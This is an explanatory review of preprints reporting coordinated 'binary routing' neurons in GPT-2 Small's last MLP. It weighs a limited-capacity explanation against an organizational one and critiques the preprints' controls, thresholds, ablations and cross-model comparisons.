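# Binary Routing in Transformer MLPs: Limited Capacity or a General Way of Organizing Computation?

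## What binary routing means and the two explanations for it

Binary routing is a pattern of activity in transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. It is a stack of layers, each with a feed-forward part called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is made up of neurons. Peter Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, reported that eight neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small switch on and off in a coordinated way. Their on/off pattern indicates how much the MLP does to a token that a linear formula could not. GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, is the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019.

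Balogh's brief tests on the next two sizes, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, did not show the binary routing seen in GPT-2 Small. One explanation for the routing is that a narrow MLP has too few neurons for anything smoother than sharp switching. The other is that trained MLPs develop it because it is useful, whatever their width. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who studies small models to understand large ones, because under the first, the pattern may apply to little besides GPT-2 Small.

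### The residual stream and the MLP

GPT-2 Small holds a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. The length of this vector is the model width. Each layer adds to the vector twice. Attention first adds information from earlier positions, and then the MLP processes each position separately and adds its own output. The final prediction therefore depends on the sum of everything the layers have added.

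Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the MLP's output as

MLP(x) = W_out · GELU(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the residual stream after layer normalization, a rescaling step that comes before every MLP in GPT-2 (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). The matrix W_in turns the 768 numbers in x into 3,072, one for each neuron; this count is called the hidden width. GELU is then applied to each of the 3,072 numbers separately, and W_out turns the results back into 768 numbers. The vectors b_in and b_out are learned constants. The two matrices together hold about 4.7 million weights per layer.

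The formula also describes a single neuron. Its input weights, a row of W_in, determine what turns it on, and its output weights, a column of W_out, determine the direction in which it pushes the residual stream. The MLP's output is the sum of the pushes from all 3,072 neurons, plus a constant.

GELU is the only nonlinear part of the MLP. Without it, the formula reduces to (W_out · W_in) · x plus a constant. The product W_out · W_in is a single 768 × 768 matrix, so that matrix and the constant could replace all 3,072 neurons.

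### GELU and one neuron at three inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined the function as GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. They derived it from a random on/off switch that passes a neuron's input x on with probability Φ(x) and otherwise outputs zero. The switch is more likely to be on when the input is larger, and its average output is xΦ(x).

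GELU's output is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. Balogh's *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) places the near-zero range below −3 and the near-linear range above 1. The approximation is accurate at the lower limit, where GELU(−3) is −0.004. It is rougher at the upper limit, where GELU(1) is 0.84, 16% below the input. GELU(2) is 1.95, only about 2% below. For positive inputs, *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) bounds the gap between input and output by e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), which is 0.054 at x = 2 and 0.004 at x = 3.

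Between the two ranges, the function curves and dips below zero. Its slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the standard normal bell curve. The slope is zero near x = −0.75, where the output reaches its minimum of about −0.17. ReLU, the older function that GELU smooths, instead outputs exactly zero for every negative input.

A toy neuron in a two-dimensional residual stream might have input weights 2 and −1, a bias of −1, and output weights 1 and 3.

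- The stream vector (2, 1) gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The neuron outputs 1.95 and adds (1.95, 5.86) to the stream.
- The vector (0, 2) gives 0 − 2 − 1 = −3. The output is −0.004, and the neuron adds practically nothing.
- The vector (0.5, 0.5) gives 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The output is −0.15, and the neuron adds (−0.15, −0.46), a weak push in the opposite direction.

The neuron is clearly on in the first case and clearly off in the second, but the third is ambiguous, so a yes/no description needs a threshold. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh counts a neuron as firing when its output exceeds 0.1, which requires an input above roughly 0.18. The third case then counts as silent. In the later preprint *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) uses the absolute value of the output, so a neuron in the dip also counts as firing if its input is between about −1.5 and −0.25. For one neuron of special interest,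 he raises the threshold to 1.0. Firing rates from the two preprints are therefore not directly comparable.

### What GELU explains and what it does not

Every GELU neuron has an off range and an on range, both before and after training, so we learn very little from the fact that neurons switch. Balogh anticipates this objection and answers that his finding is about which neurons switch together.

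Suppose one neuron fires on 80% of tokens and another on 10%. If they fire independently, both fire on about 8% of tokens. If both fire on far fewer, the cause must be the input weights and the vectors they act on, not the shape of GELU, which acts on each neuron separately. Whatever turns one neuron on tends to turn the other off.

The binary routing claim is that this kind of coordination marks which tokens get substantial nonlinear processing and which get nearly linear processing. In the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, seven "consensus neurons" fire on most tokens but not on those that get highly nonlinear processing. An "exception neuron", N2123 (named by its index), fires mainly when those seven do not. Balogh repeated the analysis on a GPT-2 Small with random, untrained weights and found no such pattern, so GELU and the architecture are not enough to produce it. This control does not distinguish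 between the two explanations, because the untrained model has the same 3,072 neurons per layer.

"Routing" here refers to a difference in the result of the computation, not in the path a token takes. Every token in GPT-2 passes through all 3,072 neurons, whereas in a mixture-of-experts model a selector sends each token to one of several MLPs. N2123 also doesn't control much, since the model predicts almost equally well with that neuron set to zero.

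"Binary" could mean that a neuron's outputs cluster at the two extremes, or that one bit per neuron, firing or silent, is enough to tell the two kinds of token apart. Balogh's evidence is better for the second meaning. When he raises the firing threshold from 0.1 to 1.0, the average firing rate of the consensus neurons drops from 74.5% to 23.4%. So on about half of all tokens, a typical consensus neuron is on the curved part of GELU, not at either extreme. Any explanation that starts from "sharp switching" has to account for these intermediate outputs.

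### Nonlinear residual, ablation and perplexity

To measure how nonlinear an MLP is on a given token, Balogh records the MLP's input x and output y at every position in a body of text. He then uses least squares to fit a matrix W and vector b so that Wx + b approximates y across all positions. The remainder, y − (Wx + b), is the nonlinear residual. The fit is the best linear approximation of the whole MLP, including the GELU, on that text, so W is not the same as the product W_out · W_in from above.

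Any GELU network should show some connection between switching and this residual. A neuron's contribution is close to linear while it stays well inside its on range, and close to zero while it stays well inside its off range. Most of the nonlinearity comes from neurons that are on for some tokens and off for others, or that operate near the bend in the GELU curve. Balogh's result is interesting because so few of the 3,072 neurons indicate so much about the total.

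His categories are also relative. "Linear" tokens are the quarter with the shortest nonlinear residuals, and "highly nonlinear" tokens are the 5% with the longest. Even a model whose MLPs are almost linear throughout would therefore have tokens labeled "highly nonlinear".

Ablation means removing a component, or setting its output to zero, to see what changes. The usual measure for language models is perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 32 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 32 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Balogh measured 32.3 for the intact GPT-2 Small and 37.7 with the last MLP's output set to zero, which shows that the model depends on that MLP but still works without it.

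Ablation shows what a finished model relies on, but not why training produced that arrangement or whether a wider MLP would have learned a different one.

### How the three models differ

The table gives the dimensions of the models Balogh compared. The layer counts and model widths match those in *MARS-M* (2025), a paper on training methods. The hidden widths come from Balogh.

| | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
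|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Model width | 768 | 1,024 | 1,280 |
| Hidden width (neurons per MLP) | 3,072 | 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Total neurons | 36,864 | 98,304 | 184,320 |

The total number of neurons is the number of layers times the hidden width, and most of its growth comes from depth. Large has five times as many neurons as Small, but each of its MLPs is only two thirds wider. In all three models, each MLP has four neurons per dimension of the residual stream.

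*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists six recent models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and MLP hidden widths of 27,648 to 32,768, about nine to eleven times that of GPT-2 Small. If narrow MLPs cause sharp switching, it should have disappeared well before models reached these widths.

### The capacity hypothesis

Balogh himself raised the capacity hypothesis and called it the most important alternative explanation for his finding. If it is correct, he wrote, binary routing is "a compression strategy rather than an organizational principle".

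According to the limited-capacity explanation, a smooth response to many different kinds of token takes many neurons, each adding a slight bend in a different place so that the sum changes gradually. An MLP with few neurons can't do this. The option that needs the fewest neurons is a coarse division, with a large correction for the tokens that most need one and almost none for the rest. With more neurons, the division should become gradual.

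Width alone cannot fully explain binary routing, because all twelve MLPs in GPT-2 Small have 3,072 neurons, yet only the last shows the full pattern of seven consensus neurons and one exception neuron. The limited-capacity hypothesis is stronger if capacity means the number of neurons relative to the computation they must perform. Balogh measured the largest nonlinear residuals in the last MLP, so it may have the least capacity in this sense.

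That leaves open what counts as more capacity. Medium and Large have more neurons per MLP than Small, so they are less constrained if capacity depends on the absolute number. But they don't have more neurons per dimension of the residual stream. If capacity depends on that ratio, a missing pattern in the larger models would be no evidence for the hypothesis. Balogh's proposed test avoids part of this difficulty. If the hypothesis is right, the pattern should become stronger in versions of GPT-2 with narrower MLPs, and it should return in larger models after pruning, which removes some of their neurons or weights.

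### The organizational account

The other explanation is that tokens differ in how much nonlinear computation they require from the last MLP. A linear function would be nearly enough for most tokens, but a minority require much more. Clearly separating the two groups is useful whether the MLP has three thousand neurons or thirty thousand.

Balogh adds what he calls a speculative reason why the separation might take an on/off form. The residual stream carries more features than it has dimensions (superposition), and the features interfere with one another, so every neuron receives a noisy input. A neuron that is clearly on or off can still signal a decision reliably, whereas a graded response passes the noise along. He compares this to Claude Shannon's work on communication over noisy channels.

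On this account, several neurons in a wider model could share the role of the exception neuron, so failing to find a counterpart of N2123 in GPT-2 Medium would not refute the account. This flexibility is also its main weakness, because if any arrangement counts as binary routing, no observation can count against it. A testable version has to specify the pattern in advance. For example, the hypothesis could be that the same search, run afresh on each model, will find a small group of neurons whose on/off states predict which new tokens have large nonlinear residuals, and that the prediction is about as good at every width.

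The two explanations partly overlap. The argument from noise depends on how crowded the residual stream is, and a stream of 1,280 dimensions may be less crowded than one of 768. The organizational account could therefore also predict weaker switching in larger models, but because of model width rather than hidden width. Comparing GPT-2 models cannot separate these two effects, since both widths grow together. The division between tokens may also persist at every size while the number of neurons sharing the work grows. A third possibility, which Balogh proposed in *Darkness Visible*, is that the pattern belongs to a model's final MLP and has little to do with width.

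### Three preprints by one author

The direct evidence comes from three preprints that Balogh wrote alone. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* and *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* date from March 2026, and *Darkness Visible* dates from April. None is marked as peer reviewed.

The three papers do not cover the same models. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* examines how well linear formulas can replace MLPs in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and four models from the Pythia family, but not in GPT-2 Small. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* studies Small in detail and briefly compares it with Medium and Large. *Darkness Visible* covers only Small. The two preprints on the switching pattern take all their main measurements from one collection of text, the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103.

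The preprints cite no replication by another group. The closest is Balogh's own report in *Darkness Visible* that a new search over 512,000 tokens recovered all seven consensus neurons. That search used the same model and collection of text as before, but the selection criteria he lists are different. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* selected neurons by how much their firing rates differed between linear and highly nonlinear tokens, while the criteria in *Darkness Visible* include firing on more than 75% of tokens. The agreement between the two searches is mildly reassuring about the choice of neurons but provides no evidence on the question of width.

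There are also signs of revision. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* cites *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* under a different subtitle and credits it with replacing about 50% of MLP computation without raising perplexity. The posted text makes a more modest claim, that 25 to 56% can be replaced in GPT-2 with a perplexity increase below 1%. Balogh has published code and data for the other two preprints, and GPT-2's weights are public, so an independent check would not take many resources.

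## The switching pattern in GPT-2 Small

Balogh numbers layers from zero, so he calls the last MLP of GPT-2 Small "Layer 11". For the main analysis, he ran the model on about 500,000 tokens of WikiText-103, in sequences of 1,024 tokens.

### From a linear fit to eight neurons

After the linear fit, Balogh compares the linear tokens (the quarter with the smallest nonlinear residuals) with the highly nonlinear ones (the top 5%). He measures how often each of the 3,072 neurons fires in each group. The eight neurons with the largest differences in firing rate make up the pattern.

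The table shows their firing rates. In the last column, the overall rates for N2123 and N2 are Balogh's, and the other six are calculated from his counts of how often each neuron fires together with N2123.

| Neuron | Linear tokens | Highly nonlinear tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2123 (exception) | 0.4% | 80.7% | 11.3% |
| N2 | 99.1% | 26.1% | 78.3% |
| N2361 | 93.2% | 22.6% | 72.1% |
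| N2460 | 86.1% | 19.8% | 79.0% |
| N2928 | 80.4% | 16.2% | 87.2% |
| N1831 | 79.9% | 17.7% | 69.3% |
| N1245 | 82.3% | 20.8% | 79.1% |
| N2600 | 74.7% | 16.1% | 56.8% |

N2123 detects highly nonlinear tokens (the top 5%) fairly well. It fires on 81% of them but on only 11.3% of all tokens, so they account for about 36% of its firings, compared with 5% for a neuron that fired at random.

The consensus neurons follow a less regular pattern. N2928 fires on 80.4% of linear tokens and 87.2% of all tokens. Since it stops firing on the most nonlinear tokens, it must be most active on the tokens in between, so its activity does not decline steadily as the residual grows.

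The link between N2123 and the residual is also partly circular. Using a different method, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists N2123 among six neurons in this MLP that have unusually large output weights but little direct influence on which token the model predicts. A neuron with large output weights adds a long vector to the residual stream when it fires. If it fires on only a few tokens, a linear formula can't reproduce the jump, so the neuron itself lengthens the nonlinear residual on those tokens. A search for neurons that track the residual is then more likely to select it, even if the other 3,071 neurons do nothing unusual on those tokens. Subtracting N2123's contribution before the linear fit would show how much of the link remains, but neither preprint reports this check.

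### The consensus gradient

Balogh next counts how many of the seven consensus neurons fire on each token, which gives a consensus level from 0/7 to 7/7. The table combines his measurements at each level. "Output length" is the average length of the vector the MLP adds to the residual stream. The last two columns come from an ablation experiment described below.

| Consensus level | Share of tokens | N2123 fires | Output length | Perplexity | Increase without the MLP |
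|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/7 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 | 5.4 | 43.3% |
| 1/7 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 | 7.3 | 32.6% |
| 2/7 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 | 12.2 | 31.6% |
| 3/7 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 | 20.3 | 26.7% |
| 4/7 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 | 19.5 | 19.1% |
| 5/7 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 | 39.1 | 17.6% |
| 6/7 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 | 49.3 | 14.7% |
| 7/7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 | 39.5 | 10.1% |

The exception neuron's firing rate falls at every step, from 94.7% to 0.5%. This drop of about 94 percentage points is the consensus gradient.

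The consensus neurons are also strongly coordinated. If each fired independently at its own overall rate, all seven would be silent together on about 23 of the 500,000 tokens, but Balogh counted 11,358 such tokens. This is probably the clearest sign that the neurons' separate firing rates don't fully explain the pattern.

Exception firing is less closely tied to low consensus than the two ends of the gradient suggest, because so few tokens are at 0/7. Only 19% of N2123's firings occur on those tokens, and 22% occur on tokens where at least four of the seven consensus neurons are firing.

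The output-length column shows that the MLP produces longer outputs at low consensus, but not that its computation is less linear, since a long output can still be a linear function of the input. Balogh does not report the length of the nonlinear residual at each consensus level, which would measure the nonlinearity directly. Some of the extra length must come from N2123, which has large output weights and fires on almost every token at 0/7.

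### How exclusive the neurons are

Balogh describes N2123 and the consensus neurons as 93 to 98% mutually exclusive. He calculates this for each pair as the share of tokens on which only one neuron fires, out of those on which at least one does. For N2123 and N2, at least one fires on 429,427 tokens and both fire on 18,259, so they are 95.7% exclusive.

Much of this near-exclusivity arises because N2123 rarely fires. If the two neurons fired independently, both would fire on 0.113 × 0.783 = 8.8% of tokens, and at least one would fire on 11.3 + 78.3 − 8.8 = 80.8%. Their exclusivity would then be 1 − 8.8/80.8, or about 89%. The trained neurons exceed this baseline by about seven percentage points.

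N2 fires on 84% of the tokens where N2123 is silent and on 32% of those where N2123 fires. When N2123 fires, the seven consensus neurons fire at rates ranging from 15% for N1831 to 40% for N2600. The association is strong, but Balogh's phrase "a hard IF/ELSE" overstates it, because under such a rule these rates would be close to zero.

The same baseline matters when Balogh varies the firing threshold. Average exclusivity rises from 95.8% at a threshold of 0.1 to 99.3% at 1.0. This doesn't necessarily show a sharper division, because all the neurons fire less often at the higher threshold, and independent neurons with those average rates would already be about 95% exclusive. The consensus gradient shrinks from 94 points to 23 but still falls at every step, so the threshold changes the size of the relationship but not its direction.

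### What the controls rule out

Balogh's first control tests whether any similar set of neurons would show the same gradient. He drew 1,000 random sets, each with seven neurons that fire on more than half of all tokens and one that fires on 1 to 10%. None matched the real gradient, and the closest reached 53.5 points. Ten sets had a larger ratio between output length at 0/7 and at 7/7 than the real set. 220 scored better than the real set on exclusivity, and Balogh accepts that this measure depends partly on firing rates.

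The comparison is uneven because the real set came from a search of all 3,072 neurons for those most closely related to the nonlinear residual, while the random sets were not selected this way. Neurons related to the same quantity are usually related to one another, so we should expect a selected set to beat random ones. N2123 also could not have been the rare neuron in a random set, because its firing rate of 11.3% is above the 10% limit.

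A fairer control would run the same search for another property of the tokens, such as word frequency. If the eight neurons it found showed an equally steep gradient, the pattern would reflect a general tendency of neurons to fire in groups. A much weaker gradient would strengthen the case that nonlinearity is special.

The other control is the untrained GPT-2 Small, in which N2123 fires on about 78% of tokens at every consensus level and the output length does not vary. But Balogh reused the eight indices from the trained model, and before training those indices refer to arbitrary neurons. The result shows that these eight neurons have no special relationship before training, as expected. To test whether GELU and the architecture can produce such a pattern by themselves, he would have to repeat the search on the untrained model. That search seems unlikely to find a gradient of 94 points,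 but the control as he ran it does not exclude a weaker one.

Balogh also estimated the uncertainty of the gradient by resampling the 500,000 tokens 10,000 times, and 95% of the results fell between 93.8 and 94.7 points. This narrow range rules out chance in the sampling of tokens as the explanation. Resampling can't show whether the gradient depends on which neurons were selected, since they stay the same in every resample, or on the single collection of text used.

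### How binary the pattern is

Balogh argues that the routing is binary because smooth formulas fail to reproduce the nonlinear residual and on/off features do as well as continuous ones.

To fit the smooth formulas, he first compressed each input from 768 numbers to the 50 directions in which the inputs vary most. He then fitted polynomials of degree two to seven to the 10% of tokens with the longest residuals in a sample of 100,000, and tested them on held-out tokens. The best fit for Layer 11 explained 26% of the variance in the residual. The preprint's abstract gives a maximum of 6% for "highly nonlinear layers", but that figure comes from Layer 9, and Layer 11 has larger residuals. He also tried sorting Layer 9 tokens into clusters and fitting each cluster separately. In Layer 11, a cubic polynomial explained 45% of the variance for paragraph-break tokens.

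These failures are weak evidence for switching. A complete polynomial of degree seven in 50 variables has about 264 million terms, and one of degree three has 23,426, while the fits used roughly 7,000 tokens. Balogh must have left out most of the higher-degree terms, and the preprint does not specify which ones he kept. If he dropped the products of different variables, the fits would miss any smooth function that depends on combinations of them. More fundamentally, a sum of GELU curves is smooth, and a low-degree polynomial can fail to fit it whether or not the neurons behave like switches.

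The paper compares on/off and continuous features by using logistic regression to distinguish the quarter of tokens with the longest residuals from the rest. Accuracy is 79.2% when eight neurons are reduced to firing or silent, and 78.8% when their full output values are used. Balogh concludes that keeping only the on/off states loses nothing essential.

Always guessing "not in the top quarter" would be right 75% of the time. Both versions do only about four percentage points better, so there was little information to lose. These eight neurons also differ from the eight in the main pattern, and only N2600 is in both sets. Balogh chose these eight for how well they separate linear tokens from a middle group, the 50th to 70th percentiles. The preprint does not report the same comparison for N2123 and its seven consensus neurons.

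On the harder task of predicting the output length, the continuous values explain 36% of the variance and the on/off states explain 22%. A neuron's firing strength therefore carries information that its on/off state does not, which is why Balogh calls the MLP a hybrid.

### Two firing rates for the same neuron

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* reports that N2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens, while *Darkness Visible* reports 70.9% at nominally the same threshold of 0.1. The likely reason is that *Darkness Visible* uses absolute values, so it also counts the neuron as firing when GELU's negative dip takes its output below −0.1. This would explain the whole difference only if N2123's output were below −0.1 on about 60% of tokens.

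Several other numbers fit this explanation. All seven consensus neurons have higher firing rates in April, and their average rises from 74.5% to 85.1%. The share of tokens at 0/7 falls from 2.3% to 0.1% (206 out of 204,800), because a token now stays at 0/7 only if none of the seven neurons is in the dip. Using the absolute value also explains how the original set can meet the April selection rule, which requires a consensus neuron to fire on more than 75% of tokens. At the March threshold, N2361, N1831 and N2600 would fail that rule.

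In the April preprint, Balogh describes the low outputs of N2123 as clustering near 0.3, which does not fit the other evidence. GELU's negative dip can't produce such values, because its absolute value never exceeds 0.17. Positive outputs near 0.3 would have counted as firing in the March analysis, where only 3.4% of tokens had outputs between 0.1 and 0.5.

The April preprint also reports that N2123's output exceeds 1.0 on 11.3% of tokens. The March figure at that threshold is 6.2%, and the sign convention can't explain the gap because it makes no difference at 1.0. Both preprints report exactly 11.3%, which is suspicious because their thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The April preprint may have carried over the earlier figure, or the code may have changed in some other way. A histogram of N2123's raw outputs would settle the matter in minutes.

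The change of definition affects the pattern. In March, N2 fires less than half as often when N2123 is active as overall. In April, five of the seven consensus neurons fire about as often on exception tokens as on all tokens, with ratios between 0.96 and 1.01. If both results are correct, the consensus neurons are often in the dip on exception tokens, and counting the dip as firing hides most of the relationship. Anyone looking for the pattern in another model would therefore need to choose a sign convention first.

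The 0/7 tokens also appear to differ in kind between the two preprints. In the March preprint, they have a perplexity of 7.7 without the MLP, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.13 for the correct next token. In the April preprint, the leading candidate has an average probability of 0.057 before the MLP. The correct token can't be more probable than the leading candidate, so the two groups can't be similar. We should treat the consensus levels in the two preprints as separate scales.

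### Removing the whole MLP

Balogh tested whether the consensus level matters for prediction by setting the entire output of the last MLP to zero and measuring perplexity at each level. Removing the output raises perplexity by 43.3% at 0/7, and the increase gets smaller at every step, down to 10.1% at 7/7. No layer follows this MLP, so removing its output at one position affects only the prediction at that position, and removals at one level can't affect the results for another.

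The result is causal evidence that the model depends more on this MLP for some tokens than for others, but only correlational evidence about the consensus neurons, because Balogh sorted tokens by those neurons' states rather than changing the states. The resulting groups also differ in other ways. With the MLP intact, perplexity is 5.4 at 0/7 and 39.5 at 7/7, so the next token is much easier to predict after a 0/7 token. Balogh attributes this to function words such as "a" and "the", but the word after "the" is usually hard to guess. Comparing tokens that are equally predictable without the MLP would show how much of the difference in the MLP's effect is associated with the consensus level.

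The percentages also don't reflect how few tokens are at low consensus. Perplexity is calculated from the average loss, so we can convert each percentage into added loss per token and multiply by the number of tokens. By this measure, tokens at 0/7 account for about 5% of the MLP's total benefit, and tokens at 5/7 and above account for 61%.

Balogh interprets the MLP's contribution at high consensus as noise, but removing it at 7/7 still changes the predicted probabilities about half as much as removing it at 0/7. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, is 0.212 at 7/7 and 0.414 at 0/7. The MLP does most of its useful work on the tokens that its supposed default mode handles.

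### Why mean probability and perplexity disagree

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh also measures the MLP's effect as the average change in the probability of the correct next token. The MLP raises this probability by 18.7 percentage points at 0/7 and 1.4 points at 4/7, but lowers it by 0.4 points at 5/7 and 2.0 points at 7/7. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero at every level, and Balogh interprets the change of sign as the MLP's shift from helpful to harmful.

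There is no such point for perplexity, which gets worse at every level in the March data when the MLP is removed. The two measures disagree because mean probability depends on absolute changes, while perplexity depends on ratios. An increase from 1% to 2% affects perplexity as much as an increase from 40% to 80%, but it affects mean probability much less.

Suppose that without the MLP, the model assigns probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01 to the correct tokens at two positions, and that with the MLP it assigns 0.80 and 0.03. The mean probability falls from 0.455 to 0.415, but perplexity improves from 10.5 to 6.5 because tripling the small probability outweighs losing a ninth of the large one.

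Stolfo and colleagues observed this trade-off in a single neuron of the same MLP, N2378, which Balogh lists among his exception neurons. When they prevented the neuron's output from rising above its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model already predicted correctly and rose on tokens where the model was confident and wrong. N2378 therefore normally acts as a hedge: it slightly raises the loss on easy tokens but avoids large errors on others. If many neurons in the MLP hedge in this way, mean probability will fall at high consensus while perplexity improves.

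Perplexity is the more appropriate measure here because it is based on the loss that GPT-2 was trained to minimize. Balogh's own count of correct predictions also shows that the MLP helps at 7/7. Among the 77,950 tokens at that level, the MLP moves the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, which raises accuracy by about five percentage points.

The choice of measure matters in practice. Balogh suggests that a model could predict better by skipping this MLP at full consensus, but leaves the overall effect on perplexity to future work. We can already estimate that effect from the March ablation. A 10.1% increase in perplexity on 25.9% of tokens would raise total perplexity by about 2.5%, from 32.3 to roughly 33.1.

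### N2123 as a readout

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* says that when the consensus neurons are inactive, N2123 "triggers the full nonlinear computation as a fallback". The architecture rules this out, because all 3,072 neurons in the layer compute their outputs at the same time from the same input vector, and none receives input from another. N2123 therefore can't turn the others on or off. It can only add its own output to the residual stream, and after Layer 11 the model only applies a final normalization and converts the result into token probabilities.

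Balogh's experiments with the single neuron are consistent with this. Setting N2123 to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1% at every consensus level, and forcing it on at high consensus has no measurable effect. He describes the neuron as diagnostic rather than causal and compares it to a display that shows the vote count in an election. This comparison fits the results better than the language of triggers and handlers used elsewhere in the two preprints.

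A single neuron might still be unimportant because others do the same job, so Balogh also removed groups. He sorted 20 neurons into three groups by how often they fire when N2123 is strongly active. Together, the 20 neurons supply about 81% of the MLP's output length on exception tokens.

- The five "Core" neurons, including N2123, supply 54% of the length. Removing them raises perplexity by 0.2%.
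- The ten "Differentiators" supply 23%, and removing them costs 1.3%.
- The five "Specialists" supply 4%, and perplexity improves by 0.3% without them.

Removing all 20 neurons worsens performance by 2.1%, more than the sum of the three groups' separate effects, so the groups partly compensate for each other. But removing the whole MLP worsens it by 16.9%, so most of the MLP's benefit comes from the other 3,052 neurons. The Core's average effect is small, but it varies with consensus. Removing the Core worsens performance by 2.4% at low consensus and improves it by 0.4% at high consensus. Balogh did not remove 20 comparable neurons from elsewhere in the MLP, so it is hard to tell whether 2.1% is a lot. Neither preprint reports an ablation of the seven consensus neurons as a group.

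It is also doubtful that the Core is specific to exceptions. In the April data, the four Core neurons other than N2123 fire about as often on exception tokens as on all tokens. They are active nearly all the time, at least when firing is defined by absolute value.

Work by Stolfo and colleagues probably explains why the Core's output is large but its effect is small. The unembedding matrix converts the final residual stream into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. About a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions have almost no influence on these scores. The six neurons they studied, which they call entropy neurons, write almost entirely into those dimensions. The six include N2123 and N2910 from Balogh's Core, and N584 and N2378 from his Differentiators.

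Entropy neurons affect the token scores indirectly, through normalization. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. A longer vector in the dimensions the unembedding doesn't use makes that divisor larger and shrinks everything else. The scores move closer together, so the model becomes less confident but keeps nearly the same ranking of tokens. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting each neuron to its average output while holding the divisor fixed. In GPT-2 Small, holding the divisor fixed removed about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss, but it made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

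Neurons of this kind can raise or lower confidence, and Gurnee and colleagues found one of each in another GPT-2 model of the same size. N2123 itself seems to raise confidence slightly in some contexts. When Stolfo and colleagues held its output down on repeated text, the model's predictions became a little more uncertain. Holding down N2378 in the same experiment reduced the uncertainty by up to 70%.

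*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) also reports that setting the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Small to their average outputs changes the loss substantially. A few neurons in this MLP can therefore matter for the loss, even though N2123 alone does not.

The repeated-text experiment also casts doubt on Balogh's claim in *Darkness Visible* that N2123 detects tokens where the model does not yet know what is happening. Stolfo and colleagues joined two copies of the same 100 tokens and found that N2123's average output changed substantially in the second copy, where the next token is easy to predict. When they disabled an attention component that detects repetition, N2123's output dropped. The neuron appears to respond to repetition, which would fit the low perplexity (5.4) that Balogh measured at 0/7 in March. Nobody has checked how many of the 0/7 tokens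 in WikiText-103 belong to repeated phrases.

N2123 is therefore a readout only in the sense that its firing correlates with low consensus, a long MLP output vector and greater harm to the model's predictions when the MLP is removed. None of the interventions shows that it controls any of them. Testing whether the consensus neurons do any routing would require changing their outputs directly and comparing the effect with that of changing seven other neurons with similar firing rates and output weights.

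## The comparison with GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large

The capacity hypothesis starts from the observation that the switching pattern in GPT-2 Small seems to disappear in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. In the main text of *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh reports that he "ran identical analyses" on the two larger models and that the pattern, with its single clear exception neuron, does not replicate. He describes their consensus gradients as "weaker or absent" and notes that this fits the capacity hypothesis.

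An appendix to the same preprint describes a much more limited test. Balogh took the index numbers of the eight exception and consensus neurons in GPT-2 Small and measured the neurons with the same numbers in Medium and Large, without searching those models for their own. In a note on the tables, he acknowledges that "these are different neurons with different learned weights" and leaves a full search to future work. He had chosen the eight neurons in Small by comparing all 3,072, so the analyses were identical only after the neurons had been chosen.

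### Why a neuron's number means nothing in another model

A neuron's index is just its position in a list. The MLP adds up the pushes from all its neurons, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Suppose we swap neurons 5 and 2123 by exchanging their rows in W_in, their entries in b_in and their columns in W_out. The MLP still computes exactly the same function. In general, for any matrix P that reorders the neurons,

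W_out · Pᵀ · GELU(P · W_in · x + P · b_in) = W_out · GELU(W_in · x + b_in)

because GELU acts on each number separately. An MLP with 3,072 neurons has 3,072! equivalent orderings, a number with more than 9,000 digits, and training has no reason to prefer one of them. Which neuron ends up in which role depends on the random weights that training starts from.

If someone trained a second GPT-2 Small from a different random start, any exception neuron in it would almost certainly have a different number. Looking up N2123 in that model would make the pattern seem not to replicate, even though the width is the same. Because we expect this test to fail at every width, we can't use it to learn about the effect of width.

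When Balogh extended the analysis to the other layers of GPT-2 Small, he searched each one separately rather than relying on index numbers. He named a different exception neuron wherever he found one, such as N1990 in Layer 7 and N1858 in Layer 10. GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large also needed their own searches.

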